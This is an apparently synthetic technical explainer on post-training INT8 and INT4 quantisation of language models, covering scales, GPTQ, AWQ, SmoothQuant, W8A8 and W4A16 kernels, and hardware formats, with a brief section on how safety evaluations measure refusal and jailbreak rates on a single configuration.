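# INT8 and INT4 quantisation in deployment: how number formats and hardware kernels change model behaviour and safety tests

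## What quantisation does to a model's numbers

Quantisation converts a neural network's numbers to a format with fewer bits. Developers usually train large language models in 16-bit arithmetic, and the people who run those models often convert them to 8-bit or 4-bit integers first, because a smaller model needs less memory and usually generates text faster. Converting a finished model without training it again is called post-training quantisation. Quantisation was in use before today's chatbots. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, devised a scheme for running image-recognition networks on mobile devices with integer arithmetic alone.

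Quantising a model slightly changes most of its numbers through rounding, and usually also changes the program that multiplies them. An engineer can make either change without the other, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Weights, activations and logits

A language model is mostly a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the multipliers, which are set during training and then stay fixed. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) gives the simplest example, in which an input of 2.0 is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 to give an output of 1.0. Real models have many layers of such connections, with billions of weights in all. The activations are the values that pass from layer to layer, and the model computes them anew for each piece of text because they depend on the input.

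Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At the far end, the last layer turns the final activations into logits, one score for each token the model could produce next. In Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, that layer turns 4,096 activations into roughly 128,000 logits, according to Red Hat's *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization* (2026). In the simplest setting the software takes the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and runs the model again. (Other settings draw the token at random, with better odds for higher logits.)

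The margin is the gap between the two highest logits. If rounding shifts these logits relative to each other by less than the margin, the same token still ranks first, but a larger shift can put a different token first, and the model then continues from different text. A flip is a test item whose answer or refusal changes between two configurations. Flips can go in both directions, so the average score may stay the same while many individual answers change.

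### Why developers compress models

A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so eight billion of them take 16 billion bytes, or 14.9 GiB (a GiB is 1,024³ bytes). Red Hat points out that on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, this leaves barely 1 GB for the activations and the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results from earlier tokens that the model reuses at every step. Serving even one user on such a card would be difficult. INT8 weights take one byte each, which reduces the total to 7.5 GiB, and INT4 weights take half a byte, which reduces it to 3.7 GiB.

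Real files are somewhat larger. Red Hat's own INT8 version of Llama 3.1 8B comes to 8.0 GiB, because the last layer stays in BF16 (one of the two common 16-bit floating-point formats, the other being FP16) and because the file also has to hold the scales described below. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize*, a conversion tool that belongs to a popular program for running models on personal computers, lists sizes and speeds for the same model in llama.cpp's own formats:

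| Format | Eight billion weights alone | Actual file | Text generation | Prompt processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (F16) | 14.9 GiB | 14.96 GiB | 29 tokens/s | 923 tokens/s |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 7.5 GiB | 7.95 GiB | 51 tokens/s | 865 tokens/s |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 3.7 GiB | 4.58 GiB | 72 tokens/s | 822 tokens/s |

The last two columns move in opposite directions because reading a prompt and generating text depend on different parts of the chip. A model reads a prompt all at once, in large matrix multiplications that keep the arithmetic units busy. It writes one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the weights from memory again for each token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the work at about two arithmetic operations per byte of weights read, which leaves most of the arithmetic units idle while they wait for data. Storing the weights in fewer bytes shortens that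 wait. In llama.cpp's figures, the 4-bit file is 3.3 times smaller than the 16-bit one and generates text 2.5 times as fast. The table does not name the chip, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute speeds.

Quantisation can speed up a model by much less than it shrinks the weights. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of seven to eight billion parameters, serving one request at a time, on four NVIDIA chips. The L4 reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%. Something other than moving bytes therefore takes up much of each step on an H100, and smaller weights cannot shorten that part. The gain is also limited in long conversations, where the key-value cache can match or exceed the weights in size (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026), because compressing the weights does not shrink the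 cache.

Integers can also speed up the arithmetic itself, but only if both the weights and the activations are integers. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (Wu, Judd and colleagues, 2020) lists INT8 matrix operations on NVIDIA's Turing chips at twice the FP16 rate and INT4 operations at four times the FP16 rate.

### Scale, zero point, rounding and clipping

INT8 has 256 possible codes and INT4 has 16. To turn a real number $x$ into a $b$-bit code, the software divides it by a scale $s$, rounds to the nearest integer, adds an offset $z$ and forces the result into the permitted range. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, write this as

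$$x_{\text{int}} = \operatorname{clamp}\left(\operatorname{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right) + z,\; 0,\; 2^b - 1\right)$$

and the step back to an approximate real value as

$$\hat{x} = s\,(x_{\text{int}} - z)$$

The scale is the distance between neighbouring codes. Any number inside the range comes back with an error of at most half a step, $s/2$, which is the rounding error. A number outside the range lands on the nearest end of it, and the difference is the clipping error. A larger scale covers a wider range and so clips less, but its steps are coarser. Whoever quantises a model has to trade one error against the other. (Some papers, that of Wu and colleagues among them, define the scale the other way up, as codes per unit.)

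The offset $z$, called the zero point, is the integer code for the real value zero. It keeps zero exact, which matters because networks use zeros constantly, for instance as padding. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) gives the example of data that range from 2.1 to 3.5. The quantiser widens the range to 0 to 3.5 so that zero has its own code, which leaves more than half of the codes unused.

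Asymmetric quantisation uses a zero point and can fit lopsided data closely. Symmetric quantisation sets $z = 0$ and spreads signed codes evenly on either side of it, usually with

$$s = \frac{\max |x|}{2^{b-1} - 1}$$

where the divisor is 127 for INT8 and 7 for INT4. This leaves the lowest code, −128 or −8, unused. Wu and colleagues regard that loss as insignificant among 256 codes but advise a second look at lower bit widths, where it costs one code in 16. They still recommend symmetric scales for weights, because a zero point on the weights adds a term to every multiplication that depends on the input, so the chip has to compute it while users wait.

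### A worked example

Symmetric quantisation of the weights 0.82, −0.31, 0.05 and −1.40 sets the scale from the largest magnitude, 1.40. The scale is 1.40/127, or about 0.011, for INT8 and 1.40/7 = 0.2 for INT4.

| Weight | INT8 code | Recovered value | INT4 code | Recovered value | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 74 | 0.816 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| −0.31 | −28 | −0.309 | −2 | −0.4 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.055 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
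| −1.40 | −127 | −1.400 | −7 | −1.4 | 0.5 |

A layer multiplies each weight by its input and adds up the products. With the original weights, the sum is 0.82 − 0.62 + 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.30. With the INT8 weights, it is about −0.28. With the INT4 weights, it is 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 − 0.7 = −0.70, more than twice the true value. Half of the INT4 error comes from the smallest weight, 0.05, which was rounded to zero and is multiplied by the largest input. The effect of a rounding error therefore depends on the activations as well as the weights.

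An asymmetric INT4 grid from −1.40 to 0.82 would do better here. Its step is 2.22/15 = 0.148 and it gives a sum of −0.37, though some of the improvement comes from several errors that happen to cancel.

A sum over only four weights is an extreme case. In Llama 3.1 8B, a typical sum has 4,096 products, and many of the rounding errors offset each other. Red Hat stresses that the remaining error passes into the next layer as a slightly wrong activation, and the model has 32 layers. Engineers reduce this error with methods such as GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant, using sample data to decide how to scale and round.

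### How many weights share a scale

In the example, one large weight, −1.40, set the scale for the other three. Letting fewer weights share a scale reduces this problem. Per-tensor quantisation uses one scale for a whole matrix (a tensor is an array of numbers). Per-channel quantisation gives each output of the layer its own scale. Per-group quantisation divides the weights into short runs, often of 128, and gives each run its own scale. The length of a run is called the group size. Splitting the four example weights into two groups of two lowers the INT4 scale for the first pair from 0.2 to 0.117, which changes the sum from −0.70 to −0.58. The second pair's scale stays at 0.2 because that pair contains −1.40.

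Extra scales take up space. hello-fri-end's *Integer Quantization* (2026) calculates that if each group of $B$ values stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero point, each $b$-bit value takes $b + 32/B$ bits in total. INT4 weights in groups of 128 therefore take 4.25 bits each. Llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format averages 4.89 bits per weight, partly because it stores some matrices at higher precision than others. Using different number formats for different layers or steps of one model is called mixed precision, and a model labelled "4-bit" can still use a good deal of it.

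The choice of scales is more limited for activations. The chip can add up integer products and rescale the total once only if every product in the sum has the same scale. This allows a scale for each token but not for each input channel. Wu and colleagues (2020) judged only per-tensor scales practical for activations, but in the INT8 tests in *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) computed a new scale for each token as the model ran.

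Kurtić and colleagues use the usual shorthand for bit widths, in which W stands for weights and A for activations. Their W8A8 models use 8-bit integers for both, with per-channel weight scales. Their W4A16 models use 4-bit weights in groups of 128 and keep activations at 16 bits. W4A4 would mean 4 bits for both.

### Simulated and native arithmetic

The example so far left the inputs unquantised, as W4A16 does. Under W8A8, the inputs 1, 2, 4 and 0.5 also become integers, with a scale of 4/127 and codes 32, 64, 127 and 16. The chip multiplies each input code by its weight code and adds the products: 2,368 − 1,792 + 635 − 2,032 = −821. It then multiplies this total by the input and weight scales to get −0.285. This is native execution, in which the quantised model runs on the low-precision routines that a deployed system uses. The accumulator holds the running total, and Nagel and colleagues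 recommend keeping it at 32 bits because sums of 8-bit products soon overflow anything narrower.

Researchers often simulate quantisation. They round each weight and activation to its code, convert the code straight back to a real number, and do all the multiplying in ordinary floating point. According to Nagel and colleagues, this method, also called fake quantisation, is much easier to set up than real low-precision hardware or routines, and it lets researchers try many options quickly. In *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used simulation on Huawei's Ascend chips to measure accuracy at 8, 4 and 3 bits, and built a partial native path only for INT8.

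The two routes agree under exact arithmetic, and a simulation of the example also gives −0.285. But real floating-point arithmetic rounds intermediate results, while the integer sum stays exact until the final rescaling. A simulation may also leave unquantised some layer that the real system quantises, which Nagel and colleagues name as one source of mismatch. A simulation captures the effect of rounding the weights and activations well, but its results may differ from those of the deployed software, and later measurements show that they sometimes do.

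A kernel is the low-level program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular chip. An inference engine is the larger program that loads a model and runs kernels to generate text. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape and colleagues, 2026) counts only standalone software as inference engines, which includes vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp but excludes general libraries such as PyTorch. An engine also handles jobs such as grouping requests into batches and managing memory, which *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) treats as design problems.

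The served configuration is the exact combination of weights file, precision, engine, kernels, settings and hardware used to answer users. Changing only one of these at a time is difficult. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) describes a comparison of several ways of running the same 16-bit models on the same hardware. Two of them shared a single copy of the model in memory, so any difference between those two had to come from other factors, such as prompt handling or default settings. Another, Ollama, downloaded its own 16-bit file in a different format, so its weights were not identical to those used by the others, despite the same nominal precision.

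### What a safety evaluation measures

Safety evaluations test how a model behaves more than how capable it is. Evaluators send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. They also wrap the same requests in adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, and count how many the model complies with. Other tests look for bias, such as different treatment of people who differ only in race or sex, and for deception, where a model misleads the user. The result is usually a rate over a fixed set of prompts. Each item's result depends on the series of tokens the model chose, and it may have chosen some of them by a thin margin.

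Evaluators normally test a model on one configuration, and cost is a large part of the reason. Covering three precisions, five engines and four chips would take 60 runs of every test, and five engines is a small selection. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a count of 200 by Pape and colleagues. Evaluators also work on the assumption that the weights determine a model's behaviour, so a result from one machine carries over to the next. If rounding and kernels add only a little noise, testing one configuration is a sensible way to save effort. Habit also plays a part. *Inference for Reasoning Models* observes that researchers have settled conventions for reporting datasets, prompt templates, sampling settings and random seeds, but none for reporting the software that runs the model. Among machine-learning papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the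 engine.

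## How INT8 and INT4 models are made and run

An INT8 model usually runs with 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W8A8), so the chip multiplies integers by integers. An INT4 model usually runs with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations (W4A16). Its 4-bit codes only save space, because the chip expands each weight back to a 16-bit number before multiplying it. "INT4" therefore usually describes only how a file stores the weights.

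### The W8A8 path

The conversion tool quantises the weights once, in advance, and writes the INT8 codes and their scales to a file. The activations depend on the user's text, so the engine has to quantise them as it runs. Each linear layer (one that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights) takes four steps:

1. The kernel divides the incoming 16-bit activations by their scale and rounds them to INT8 codes.
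2. The chip multiplies activation codes by weight codes.
3. It adds the products in a 32-bit integer accumulator.
4. The kernel multiplies each finished total by the activation scale and the weight scale, which turns it back into a floating-point number for the next operation.

A sum of 4,096 products of INT8 codes is at most about 66 million, far below the 32-bit limit of 2.1 billion. With 16 bits, adding just three of the largest products would cause an overflow.

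Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, write the whole operation as

$$\mathbf{Y} = \operatorname{diag}(\boldsymbol{\Delta}_X)\,(\bar{\mathbf{X}}\,\bar{\mathbf{W}})\,\operatorname{diag}(\boldsymbol{\Delta}_W)$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{X}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{W}}$ are the integer codes, $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_X$ holds one scale per token and $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_W$ one scale per output channel. Both sets of scales sit outside the integer product, so the kernel's main loop contains nothing but fast integer instructions.

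The activation scale can be static or dynamic. To set a static scale, the developer runs sample texts through the model beforehand, a step called calibration. The scale then needs no computation at run time, but if a user's text produces larger activations than any of the samples did, the kernel clips them. A dynamic scale is computed from the activations at run time. AMD's *Quantizing with Rotation and SmoothQuant* lists four common W8A8 schemes, two static and two dynamic. One gives each token its own activation scale, and the other three use one scale for the whole activation matrix. If that shared scale is dynamic and the matrix holds tokens from several users' requests, a large activation in one request can change how the kernel rounds activations in the others.

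Dynamic scales take time to compute. In Luo and colleagues' partial INT8 path on Huawei's Ascend chips, the integer multiplication kernels sped up some components, but quantising activations at run time cancelled much of that speedup.

### The W4A16 path

Computers address memory in bytes, so the conversion tool packs two 4-bit codes into each byte. The kernel then has to undo the packing:

1. It reads the packed codes and the group scales from memory.
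2. It separates the codes with bit shifts and masks.
3. It subtracts the zero point, if there is one, and multiplies each code by its group's scale to get a 16-bit weight.
4. It multiplies these weights by the 16-bit activations and adds the products to a floating-point running total.

The expansion in step 3 is necessary because the hardware has no instruction that multiplies an INT4 number by an FP16 number (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023, *AWQ*). It also has to happen inside the main loop, because with groups of 128, a sum of 4,096 products uses 32 different scales, so the kernel cannot leave the rescaling until the end as a W8A8 kernel does.

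When a model is serving one request, expanding a weight takes more instructions than using it. Lin and colleagues count a shift, a mask and a scaling operation to expand each weight, and a single multiply-and-add to use it. Kernel writers reduce the number of instructions by choosing the order in which they pack the codes. On ARM processors, Lin and colleagues interleave 32 weights in a 128-bit register so that three instructions unpack all of them, whereas a conventional order needs three instructions per weight.

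Where the expanded weights are stored also affects speed. A simple implementation expands the whole matrix, writes it back to memory in 16 bits and then runs an ordinary 16-bit multiplication. *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025) calls this approach common but inefficient, since the chip still moves the full-size weights. Faster kernels expand each weight just before multiplying with it and never write the result to main memory. The best known is MARLIN, which Frantar, Castro and colleagues designed for NVIDIA's Ampere chips (*MARLIN*, 2024). It fetches the next weights while it is still expanding and multiplying the current ones. Engineers later extended it to AWQ files, and a similar kernel, Machete, runs on the newer Hopper chips.

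W8A8 kernels add integers exactly, but W4A16 kernels add floating-point numbers, which introduces rounding errors that depend on the order of addition. Two W4A16 kernels that split the same sum differently can therefore return slightly different totals from identical weights.

### When each path is faster

W4A16 helps most when memory reads limit the chip's speed. Lin and colleagues timed a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in FP16 on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, with one request at a time. Reading a 200-token prompt took 10 milliseconds, and writing 20 tokens took 310 milliseconds. The card can do about 165 arithmetic operations for each byte it reads, but generating text in FP16 needs only about one. Storing the weights in 4 bits raises that to about four, still far below the card's limit.

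Serving several requests together increases the arithmetic done per weight read, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token in the batch. Frantar and colleagues calculate when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck on an A10, a data-centre card that does about 200 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. A 4-bit weight is half a byte, so reading it leaves time for about 100 operations. Each token needs two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Memory is therefore the bottleneck up to a batch of about 50 tokens, and smaller weights save time. In larger batches, arithmetic is the bottleneck and W4A16 has no advantage, because it does the same 16-bit multiplications as the original model and also has to expand the weights.

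Measurements fit this pattern but differ on the batch size at which the advantage ends. For a single large layer, Frantar and colleagues found MARLIN about 3.9 times as fast as FP16 up to batches of 16 to 32, and still 1.5 times as fast at 128. In whole models running on vLLM, its best speed-up was 2.8 times, at a batch of 16. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) found that the advantage of low-bit weights shrank at a batch of 64 and disappeared by 256. In *LMDeploy Accelerates Mixed-Precision LLM Inference with TurboMind* (2025), MARLIN was up to 20% slower than FP16 at a batch of 64, while LMDeploy's own 4-bit kernel stayed level with FP16. Frantar and colleagues and the LMDeploy team were each presenting their own kernels, and the tests used different models and matrix sizes, so no single batch size marks the crossover for every system.

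W8A8 helps in both situations because it halves the memory traffic for weights and uses the chip's faster integer arithmetic. The faster arithmetic makes it the better choice for long prompts and busy servers, where arithmetic is the limit. When Kurtić and colleagues timed both formats on vLLM, W4A16 was the cheapest way to serve one request at a time, while W8A8 gave the highest throughput under continuous batching, in which the engine adds new requests to a running batch as others finish.

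The kernel can matter as much as the number of bits. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* compared four ways of running a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an L4, a card from NVIDIA's Ada generation:

| Weights and kernel | Time per token | Speed relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 62.3 ms | 1.0× |
| 4-bit, bitsandbytes (NF4) | 59.4 ms | 1.05× |
| 4-bit, AWQ with MARLIN | 45.2 ms | 1.4× |
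| 4.25-bit, ExLlamaV2 | 17.4 ms | 3.6× |

All three quantised versions store roughly four bits per weight. The paper attributes much of the gap between the last two to tuning, since MARLIN is tuned for Ampere chips and ExLlamaV2 has multiplication routines tuned for Ada. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kernels, because each row also uses its own weights file, and NF4 spaces its 16 codes unevenly while INT4 spaces them evenly. Still, the comparison explains why *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) treats a 4-bit file without an optimised kernel as a different deployment configuration. Switching kernels for speed also changes the arithmetic used to compute every answer.

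### Activation outliers

Rounding activations to INT8 is harder than rounding weights, because a few activations in a large language model are far bigger than the rest. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that these outliers spread as models grow, from some layers in small models to every layer and about 75% of token positions at around 6.7 billion parameters. A model of that size had about 150,000 outliers in a single sequence, all in only six feature dimensions (positions, or channels, in the list of activations that represents each token).

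A quantiser cannot simply clip the outliers, because the model's predictions depend heavily on those few dimensions. When Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 600 to 1,000%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

If the quantisation range is wide enough to include the outliers, all other values lose precision. Xiao and colleagues report that outliers are about 100 times larger than typical activations. With one scale for the whole matrix, a channel whose largest value is a hundredth of the overall maximum can use only two to three of the 256 INT8 levels (256/100).

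A separate scale for each channel would solve this, since the outliers stay in the same channels from token to token. Xiao and colleagues tested this on OPT-66B, an older 66-billion-parameter model from Meta. Average accuracy on four tasks was 69.5% in FP16. With INT8 activations, it was 33.1% using one scale for the whole matrix, 32.9% using one per token and 69.4% using one per channel. But the per-channel result was simulated, because fast INT8 kernels need one scale for all the products in a sum and so cannot run that scheme.

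Dettmers and colleagues solved the problem with LLM.int8(), which splits the multiplication in two. It multiplies every dimension that contains a value above 6.0 in 16 bits and the rest in INT8, then adds the results. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, at most seven dimensions had to be multiplied in 16 bits. The method preserved accuracy, but the extra steps could make models below 6.7 billion parameters slower than they were in FP16. The user's input determines which dimensions cross the threshold, so the arithmetic can change from one input to the next.

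Outliers vary in severity between models. Kurtić and colleagues found that plain per-token scales worked well for Llama 3.1 at 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, and only the 70-billion-parameter version lost noticeable accuracy without further treatment.

### SmoothQuant: moving scale into the weights

SmoothQuant, the treatment Kurtić and colleagues used for the 70-billion-parameter model, makes activations easier to round by making the weights somewhat harder to round. It divides each activation channel $j$ by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same factor:

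$$\mathbf{Y} = \left(\mathbf{X}\operatorname{diag}(\mathbf{s})^{-1}\right)\left(\operatorname{diag}(\mathbf{s})\,\mathbf{W}\right)$$

The two factors cancel, so the output is the same before rounding. Xiao and colleagues choose the factor from the largest activation and the largest weight in each channel:

$$s_j = \frac{\max|\mathbf{X}_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|\mathbf{W}_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the difficulty moves into the weights. At $\alpha = 0.5$, each channel's largest activation and largest weight become equal. Suppose an outlier channel has activations up to 100 and an ordinary channel has activations up to 1, with weights up to 1 in both. The outlier channel gets a factor of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so its activations and weights both reach 10. The ordinary channel gets a factor of 1 and does not change. Under a single activation scale, the ordinary channel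 now has about 26 levels, up from between two and three.

Xiao and colleagues found 0.5 suitable for most of their models and used 0.75 for one with more severe outliers. They found the largest activations through calibration on 512 sentences of training text. The tool can usually build the division into the preceding layer's stored parameters, so the division adds no work at run time. After smoothing, an ordinary W8A8 kernel can run the model.

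Developers often combine SmoothQuant with a second method for rounding the weights. For example, a W8A8 recipe in vLLM's documentation applies SmoothQuant at a strength of 0.8, then uses GPTQ to quantise every linear layer except the output layer.

### GPTQ: correcting errors column by column

GPTQ rounds the weights one after another and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to make up for each error. It works on one layer at a time. Given a layer's weights $\mathbf{W}$ and its inputs $\mathbf{X}$ from calibration texts, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, look for quantised weights $\widehat{\mathbf{W}}$ that minimise the error in the layer's output:

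$$\min_{\widehat{\mathbf{W}}}\;\lVert \mathbf{W}\mathbf{X} - \widehat{\mathbf{W}}\mathbf{X} \rVert_2^2$$

Rounding each weight to the nearest code minimises the error in each weight, which is a different aim, as the earlier worked example showed.

The matrix $\mathbf{H} = 2\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^{\top}$, called the Hessian, records how large each input tends to be and which inputs rise and fall together. It contains the second derivatives of the output error, which is why papers call GPTQ a second-order method. After rounding weight $w_q$, GPTQ changes the remaining weights by

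$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = -\frac{w_q - \operatorname{quant}(w_q)}{[\mathbf{H}^{-1}]_{qq}}\,(\mathbf{H}^{-1})_{:,q}$$

The correction goes mostly to weights whose inputs vary together with the input of $w_q$, since those can best replace what rounding took away.

An earlier method used the same formula but chose the best weight to round next separately for each row of the matrix, which took too long for large models. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order worked nearly as well, so GPTQ rounds the same column in every row at once and shares one Hessian between the rows. It processes the columns in blocks of 128 and updates the rest of the matrix only after finishing each block, which suits the memory of a GPU (a graphics processor, the usual chip for language models). To keep small numerical errors from building up, it computes the quantities it needs from $\mathbf{H}^{-1}$ in advance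 and adds a small constant to the diagonal of $\mathbf{H}$. With these changes, the team quantised a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on one GPU.

New work still usually starts from GPTQ. *G²PTQ* (2026) calls GPTQ and its variants the de facto standard, and notes that two of GPTQ's simplifications are treating each layer in isolation and assuming that training has left no first-order gradient to account for.

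### AWQ: protecting the weights that meet large activations

AWQ uses the same multiply-and-divide step as SmoothQuant, but to reduce rounding error in the most important weights. It keeps the activations in 16 bits, so it doesn't have to make them easier to quantise.

Lin and colleagues first tested which weights matter most, using 3-bit weights in OPT-6.7B. Keeping the 1% of channels with the largest activations in FP16 cut perplexity from 23.5 to 11.4, close to the unquantised model's 10.9. Choosing the channels with the largest weights instead barely helped. Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for kernels, however, so Lin and colleagues looked for a way to protect the high-activation channels without mixing precisions.

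Their solution multiplies an important weight by a factor $s$ above 1 before rounding and divides its activation by $s$. The rounding error averages about a quarter of a step whatever the weight. If the group's largest weight does not change, the step does not change either, and the division by $s$ then shrinks the error in the output. With $\Delta$ for the old step and $\Delta'$ for the new one, the error changes by the ratio

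$$\frac{\Delta'}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{1}{s}$$

If $s$ is too large, the scaled weight becomes the largest in its group, the step grows, and the other weights in the group lose precision. In the OPT-6.7B test, perplexity rose from 11.9 with a factor of 2 to 12.4 with a factor of 4. AWQ sets $s$ to each channel's average activation raised to a power between 0 and 1. It tries 20 powers and keeps the one that gives the smallest output error.

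The four weights from the earlier worked example show how AWQ and GPTQ differ. Their inputs were 1, 2, 4 and 0.5, the INT4 step was 0.2, and the correct sum was −0.30. In the table, the AWQ calculation scales up only the third weight, by a factor of 4. The GPTQ calculation uses the single set of inputs as all the calibration data and omits the small constant on the diagonal.

| Original weight | Plain rounding | GPTQ | AWQ |
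|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.31 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −1.40 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| **Sum (correct: −0.30)** | −0.70 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| **Sum if the last input is 2 (correct: −2.40)** | −2.80 | −1.20 | −2.60 |

AWQ preserves the small weight that is multiplied by the largest input. GPTQ gets the sum exactly right by moving all the accumulated error into the last weight, but the result is much worse once the last input changes. In practice GPTQ rarely distorts a weight this badly, because many calibration texts constrain the correction, but it can still lose some accuracy when the inputs differ from those texts. Lin and colleagues calibrated 3-bit models on medical abstracts and tested them on company emails, and vice versa. Compared with models calibrated on matching text, perplexity was 0.5 to 0.6 higher with AWQ and 2.3 to 4.9 higher with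 GPTQ.

The choice of calibration data and settings can change whether GPTQ or AWQ scores higher. With better calibration texts and a different clipping rule, Kurtić and colleagues got higher scores from GPTQ than from AWQ on open-ended tasks. Random tokens were good enough to calibrate their 8-billion-parameter model at INT8 but reduced its accuracy at INT4. Two files labelled "INT4, GPTQ, group size 128" can therefore hold different weights if they were made with different calibration data or settings.

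GPTQ and AWQ determine which codes are stored in the model file, but not how a chip multiplies them. Frantar and colleagues stress that MARLIN's techniques do not depend on the method that produced the codes.

### Llama.cpp's 4-bit formats

Llama.cpp stores models in a file format called GGUF, which supports several 4-bit layouts. All of them use more than four bits per weight, because they also store scales for small groups of weights. The simplest layout, Q4_0, stores one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, which adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5 bits.

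Q4_K fits both a scale and a minimum for each block into the same space by quantising them too. Each block of 32 weights has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, which acts as a zero point. Eight blocks form a super-block of 256 weights, with two 16-bit numbers for recovering the block scales and minimums. The total is 256 × 4 + 8 × 12 + 2 × 16 = 1,152 bits, which is again 4.5 bits per weight.

The popular Q4_K_M files average even further above four bits per weight because they mix formats. The M stands for medium, a recipe that stores some of the more sensitive matrices in a 6-bit layout and most of the others in Q4_K, which brings the average for Llama 3.1 8B to the 4.89 bits given earlier. Although the format determines how the file stores the weights, how they are multiplied depends on which of llama.cpp's kernels runs on the user's machine.

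### Rotations for 4-bit activations

SmoothQuant alone is not enough for 4-bit activations, which have only 16 codes. Many W4A4 methods therefore rotate the activations before quantising them, replacing each value with a mixture of values from several channels so that no single channel holds the outlier.

If four activations are 8, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.2, the step in symmetric INT4 is 8/7 = 1.14, so the three small values all round to zero. A Hadamard transform, which adds and subtracts the values and then rescales them, turns the four into 4.1, 3.5, 4.3 and 4.1. The largest value is now 4.3, so the step falls to 0.61. Rounding these and reversing the transform gives 8.29, 0.31, −0.31 and 0.31, so the large value is slightly off but the small ones no longer become zero.

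Luo and colleagues describe scaling and rotation as cases of one general rule:

$$\mathbf{Y} = (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{T}^{-1})(\mathbf{T}\mathbf{W})$$

SmoothQuant and AWQ use a diagonal $\mathbf{T}$, which scales each channel separately, while rotation methods use an orthogonal $\mathbf{T}$, which mixes the channels. A tool can usually merge the scaling into the preceding operation before the model runs. Rotations do not pass through operations such as layer normalisation in the same way, so the engine usually has to compute some of them at run time.

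That extra step needs its own fast kernel. Luo and colleagues found no optimised Hadamard kernel for Ascend chips, so they tested FlatQuant, a rotation-based method that uses more standard operations. They could only simulate its 4-bit arithmetic. For NVIDIA hardware, Kurtić and colleagues wrote in 2025 that W4A4 still lacked robust support in high-performance inference engines. Rotation is also used outside W4A4. AMD offers it with SmoothQuant for INT8, and *REAL-Q* (2026) applies it before a GPTQ-style procedure.

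### What stays in higher precision

A quantised model still does part of its work in 16-bit or 32-bit floating point. Quantisation mainly targets the large linear layers because they hold most of the weights. Dettmers and colleagues report that these layers account for 95% of the parameters and 65 to 85% of the computation in models of 6.7 billion parameters or more.

Developers commonly leave these parts alone:

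- **Embeddings**, the table that turns each token into its first set of activations. The model looks rows up in this table and does not multiply by it, so integer arithmetic would bring no speed-up.
- **The output layer**, which produces the logits. An error here goes directly into the choice of token. The W8A8 recipe in vLLM's documentation skips this layer explicitly.
- **Normalisation and softmax**, which rescale activations and turn scores into proportions. Both are cheap next to the matrix multiplications, and SmoothQuant keeps them in FP16. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, note that running a model entirely on integers means redesigning these operations.

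Researchers handle attention less consistently. The model compares tokens by multiplying activations by other activations, not stored weights. Xiao and colleagues ran these multiplications in INT8, while Kurtić and colleagues quantised only the linear layers in their W8A8 models.

The precision of the key-value cache also varies. Luo and colleagues stored it in 8 bits for their SmoothQuant tests and wrote the format as W8A8KV8, while the LMDeploy team tested W4A16 with an 8-bit cache. Song and colleagues warn that cache errors may accumulate from one token to the next. The label W4A16 does not specify the cache's precision, so two systems with the same label and weights file can behave differently in long conversations.

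### Which chips run which format

A chip runs a format natively if its multiplication units accept numbers in that format. llm-compressor's *int8 Weight and Activation Quantization*, a guide to a conversion tool for vLLM, lists four NVIDIA generations for INT8: Turing, Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper. Ada and Hopper can also multiply FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format whose values are more closely spaced near zero, so Kurtić and colleagues used FP8 for W8A8 on those two generations and INT8 on Ampere and older chips. Blackwell, the next generation, added FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, to NVIDIA's data-centre chips.

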